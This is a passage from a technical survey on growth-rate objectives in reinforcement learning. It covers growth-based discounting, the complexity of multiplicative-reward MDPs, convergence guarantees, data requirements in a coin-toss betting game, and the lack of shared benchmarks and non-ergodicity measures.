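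The discount factor in these examples comes from outside the growth objective. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2019) instead derives discounting from growth. In its model, a person chooses between two certain payments, a smaller one after a wait H and a larger one after a further delay D, and prefers whichever makes wealth grow faster. The discount function is the ratio of the earlier payment to the later one at which both options give the same growth rate.

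The answer depends on how wealth grows and on when the person can choose again. A day labourer who can do only one job a day chooses again the next evening, however quickly she finishes, while a freelancer can start another project as soon as she finishes one and gets paid.

| How wealth grows | Next choice at a fixed time | Next choice when the payment arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Additively | No discounting | 1/(1 + D/H) |
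| Exponentially at rate r | e^(−rD) | About e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H) for small payments |

With a fixed time and additive growth, only the size of the payment matters. With exponential growth, the person can reinvest the earlier payment at rate r, which gives the exponential discounting of standard economics.

The freelancer discounts hyperbolically because she compares payments per unit of time. If she can earn 100 from a one-month project or 150 from a two-month project, she takes the shorter one, which pays 100 a month rather than 75. If both payments were a year further away, she would compare 100/13 with 150/14 and choose the longer project. Her preference switches when the earlier payment is two months away. Psychologists observe such reversals in experiments and often treat them as a bias, but Adamou and colleagues attribute them to a change in circumstances, since the person prefers faster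 growth throughout.

Their model also predicts that richer people are more patient. In their example, a person can have $1,000 after one year or $2,500 after two, and savings earn 3% a year. For someone with $500, wealth grows at a rate of about 1.1 per year with the earlier payment and 0.9 with the later one, so they take the earlier payment. For someone with $5,500, the rates are 0.19 and 0.21, so they wait. The preference switches at a wealth of about $2,277.

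This result depends heavily on the assumption that growth continues at the same rate. If the person with $500 took $1,000 each year, she would have about $2,560 after two years, less than the $3,030 she would have had by waiting. To keep growing at the rate that made the earlier payment attractive, she would need a payment of about $3,000 in the second year. As the wait for the earlier payment approaches zero, its growth rate goes to infinity, and Adamou and colleagues acknowledge that the model then loses realism because nobody could repeat the choice that often.

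### Why the link to reinforcement learning is open

Baumann and colleagues cite this work in their tutorial but say that connecting it to reinforcement learning is an open question. They also list a proper treatment of the discount factor among the field's remaining challenges.

The usual Bellman equation multiplies the value of the next state by the same discount factor γ at every step. Of the four cases, only exponential discounting works this way, with γ = e^(−r). With hyperbolic discounting, the relative weight of two future rewards changes as they get closer, so a plan that is best today may not be best tomorrow.

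The model also assumes that payments are certain, and Adamou and colleagues leave uncertain payments for later work. A learning agent's rewards, however, depend on chance and on its own future actions. The background growth rate r is another problem, because in a game like the coin toss the agent's policy determines how fast its wealth grows.

An agent that receives raw rewards still needs them transformed, even if γ is set from the best growth rate. In the coin toss, this gives γ ≈ 0.9938, and the expected discounted return is then infinite for every stake above about 12.5%.

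### The cost of computing an infinite product

The algorithms described so far learn from experience. In *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) ask how hard it is to compute the best policy exactly when the model is known. Each state in their model has a positive factor, and the return is the product of the factors along an infinite run. They take the limit along each run and then average over runs.

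One of their examples is a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, with both equally likely. The expected population rises by 2.5% a year, but the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor is negative, so the population dies out in almost every run and the infinite product of these factors has an expected value of 0.

In a chain in which every state can reach every other, the expected product is 0 if the average log factor is negative and infinite if it is positive. In the coin toss, every stake between 0 and 50% therefore scores infinity, every stake above 50% scores 0, and not playing scores 1. The criterion separates growth from ruin, but it gives a 1% stake the same score as the Kelly fraction.

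At exactly 50%, log wealth is a random walk without drift, which eventually passes every level in both directions. The product has no limit, so Baier and colleagues distinguish its upper limit, which is infinite here, from its lower limit, which is 0. If the bettor can stop at any time, they can raise the lower limit by waiting until wealth reaches a high target, which happens with probability one, and then stopping. Since the target can be arbitrarily high, the best expected value is infinite. To achieve it, a policy may need unlimited memory to keep track of accumulated wealth.

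Averaging over runs can still favour rare outcomes if the run ends in an absorbing state. Baier and colleagues give an example in which one action multiplies the return by 4, and another multiplies it by 2, then repeats with probability 2/5 and otherwise stops. The repeating action has the higher expected product, 6, but the lower expected logarithm. It ends with 2 in 60% of runs and with more than 4 in 16%. An agent that cares about a typical run should therefore take the certain 4, so the criterion is not a substitute for the logarithm.

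Their complexity results depend on the problem of deciding which of two products of powers is larger. The products could be 2^a × 7^b and 3^c × 5^d, with exponents hundreds of digits long, which would make them too large to write out. Comparing their logarithms usually gives the answer quickly, but if the logarithms are very close, they may have to be computed to a great many digits. No polynomial-time method is known for all cases, although one exists if either of two conjectures in number theory is true.

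| Problem | What Baier and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| Is the average log factor of a strongly connected chain exactly zero? | Polynomial time |
| Is it positive? | As hard as comparing products of powers |
| What is the expected product in a Markov chain? | Polynomial time, if comparing products of powers is |
| What is the best expected product in an MDP? | Polynomial space |
| The same, if every policy almost surely reaches an absorbing state | Polynomial time |

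Polynomial space means the required memory grows moderately with problem size, though the running time may still grow exponentially. The results assume finitely many states and rational probabilities and factors. A factor of zero causes no difficulty, because a run that meets one has a product of 0, whereas the logarithm of that product would be minus infinity.

The results also apply to exponential utility, which turns a sum of rewards into a product. The second row of the table matters most for growth, because it means that even deciding whether a fixed policy makes money in the long run can be hard. This hardness applies to exact answers, so a designer who can tolerate a tiny error in the growth rate can round the logarithms and solve an ordinary average-reward MDP in polynomial time.

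### Guarantees, data and settings

The learning methods differ more in their assumptions and in what the user must supply. The table lists each approach's strongest guarantee and the hardest task its developers tried it on.

| Approach | Guarantee | Must the dynamics be known? | Does it need whole runs? | Settings to choose | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of wealth | Average-reward Q-learning converges with a finite table, weakly communicating states, and positive factors that don't depend on wealth | Only that wealth compounds | No | None of its own | Coin toss |
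| Derived transformation | Maximises growth if the drift and volatility meet the condition from Itô's rule | Yes | No | None | Coin toss, with the logarithm |
| Learned transformation | No convergence proof | No | Yes | Smoothing of the fitted curve | Reacher |
| Geometric-mean term | Values converge if the growth rate is already known | No | No, only N steps | λ, N and window overlap | Lunar Lander |
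| Longer episodes | No convergence proof | No, but the agent must be able to repeat the choice | In the staking test | Rounds per episode M | Two betting games |
| Exponential or power utility | Borkar's Q-learning converges with a finite table if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every policy | No | Only for the version of REINFORCE | β or θ | Acrobot |
| CVaR, with the amount still needed as part of the state | Dynamic programming finds the best policy | Yes | No | α and the grid for the extra state variable | Five-round casino game |

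The strongest guarantees hold for finite tables or known models. None of the guarantees covers neural networks, which most of the larger tests used. The algorithms in those tests might still work well, but the theorems give little reason to expect it.

The assumptions can also be hard to check. The theory in *Beyond expected value* assumes that the rewards have an ergodicity transformation, but most combinations of drift and volatility have none. The algorithm itself never uses the transformation.

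A faster contraction does not necessarily reduce computation. With γ = 0.99, the N-step operator in *Beyond expected value* needs about 137 applications at N = 5 to shrink the error by a factor of 1,000, compared with 687 at N = 1. But each application at N = 5 consists of five one-step updates, so the total work is the same.

Learning the transformation adds computation. If each local fit in LOESS uses a fixed share of the data, a straightforward implementation takes time proportional to the square of the run's length. This is manageable for 1,000 steps, but a run 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as much computation. The REINFORCE version also fits a new curve after every episode. Baumann and colleagues list this trade-off between robustness and computation among the questions for future work.

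Settings add to the compute a method needs because users have to test different values. For the geometric-mean term, testing every combination of ten values of λ, four window lengths and both kinds of window takes 80 training runs, not counting repeats to average out luck.

### How much data a good stake requires

Even with the right objective and no settings to tune, learning from a noisy reward can take a lot of data. In the coin toss, a 25% stake grows at 0.621% a round and a 20% stake at 0.596%, a difference of about 0.025 percentage points. An agent that tests each stake on separate tosses needs about 900,000 rounds of each for the better stake to come out ahead with 95% probability.

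The agent can reduce this to about 22,000 rounds by calculating what both stakes would have earned on the same tosses, since most of the luck then cancels out. This works for the coin toss because the stake does not affect the coin. In most reinforcement-learning tasks, the agent sees only the result of the action it took, so it can't make this comparison without a simulator.

The slow learning matters less than it appears to from these numbers, because a 20% stake still gives 96% of the best growth rate. But a small difference between two trained policies is weak evidence about their objectives unless the researchers trained many agents with each objective.

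### The lack of a shared benchmark

The tests behind the table differ too much to support a ranking of the methods. The coin toss comes closest to a common benchmark, but researchers report medians and means for the learned transformation, while the tutorial shows only plots of individual runs for the geometric-mean term and for longer episodes. Verbruggen and colleagues use other betting games.

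Several of the methods have also been tested on cart-pole, but in different versions. Baumann and colleagues, for example, doubled the pole's length from 0.5 to 1 for testing, whereas Noorani and colleagues also tried shorter poles. Scores from these tests therefore can't be compared with one another, and rewards don't compound in any of them.

According to the tutorial, the three algorithms it reviews have so far worked only on relatively simple tasks, and extending them to more complex ones will probably take significant work.

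A fair comparison on the coin toss would take little compute. Researchers could give every method the same number of training rounds, train many agents with each, and report the distribution of their growth rates, using a constant 25% stake as a reference. Repeating the test with additive rewards and with a risk of total loss would show which methods depend on compounding.

### Measuring how non-ergodic a task is

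A wider benchmark would need a way to choose tasks in which the average over runs is misleading. Baumann and colleagues point to measures from physics that quantify how far a process is from being ergodic, and they expect their transformation to help more when the average over runs differs more from the average over time within a single run. But they say in their tutorial that reinforcement learning still lacks a principled measure that researchers can estimate from data.

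One natural test is to run a policy many times, compute the average reward along each run, and check whether these averages agree more closely as the runs get longer. This would detect non-ergodicity in the bridge example from the previous section, where the averages stay at 10 or 0 however long the runs are. It would probably miss it in the coin toss, because with a full stake and a starting wealth of 100, almost every run of 1,000 rounds loses nearly everything and averages about −0.1 per round. The runs agree almost perfectly, and the sample is unlikely to include the rare lucky ones that account for the expected value.

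Another candidate is the difference between the growth rate of expected wealth and the growth rate along one run. In the coin toss, the difference is about 0.10 per round at a full stake, 0.006 at the Kelly fraction and zero for an agent that never bets. It therefore measures a policy rather than a task. It is also hard to estimate, because expected wealth depends on the same rare runs.

A more useful number for choosing an objective would be the growth an agent gives up by maximising expected return instead of growth rate. In the coin toss, this is about 0.059 per round, because the growth rate is 0.006 at the Kelly fraction and -0.053 at a full stake. Calculating it requires finding the best policy under each objective, which is easy in the coin toss but not in a task such as Lunar Lander. Points in Lunar Lander don't compound and can be negative, so researchers would first have to decide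 what growth means.
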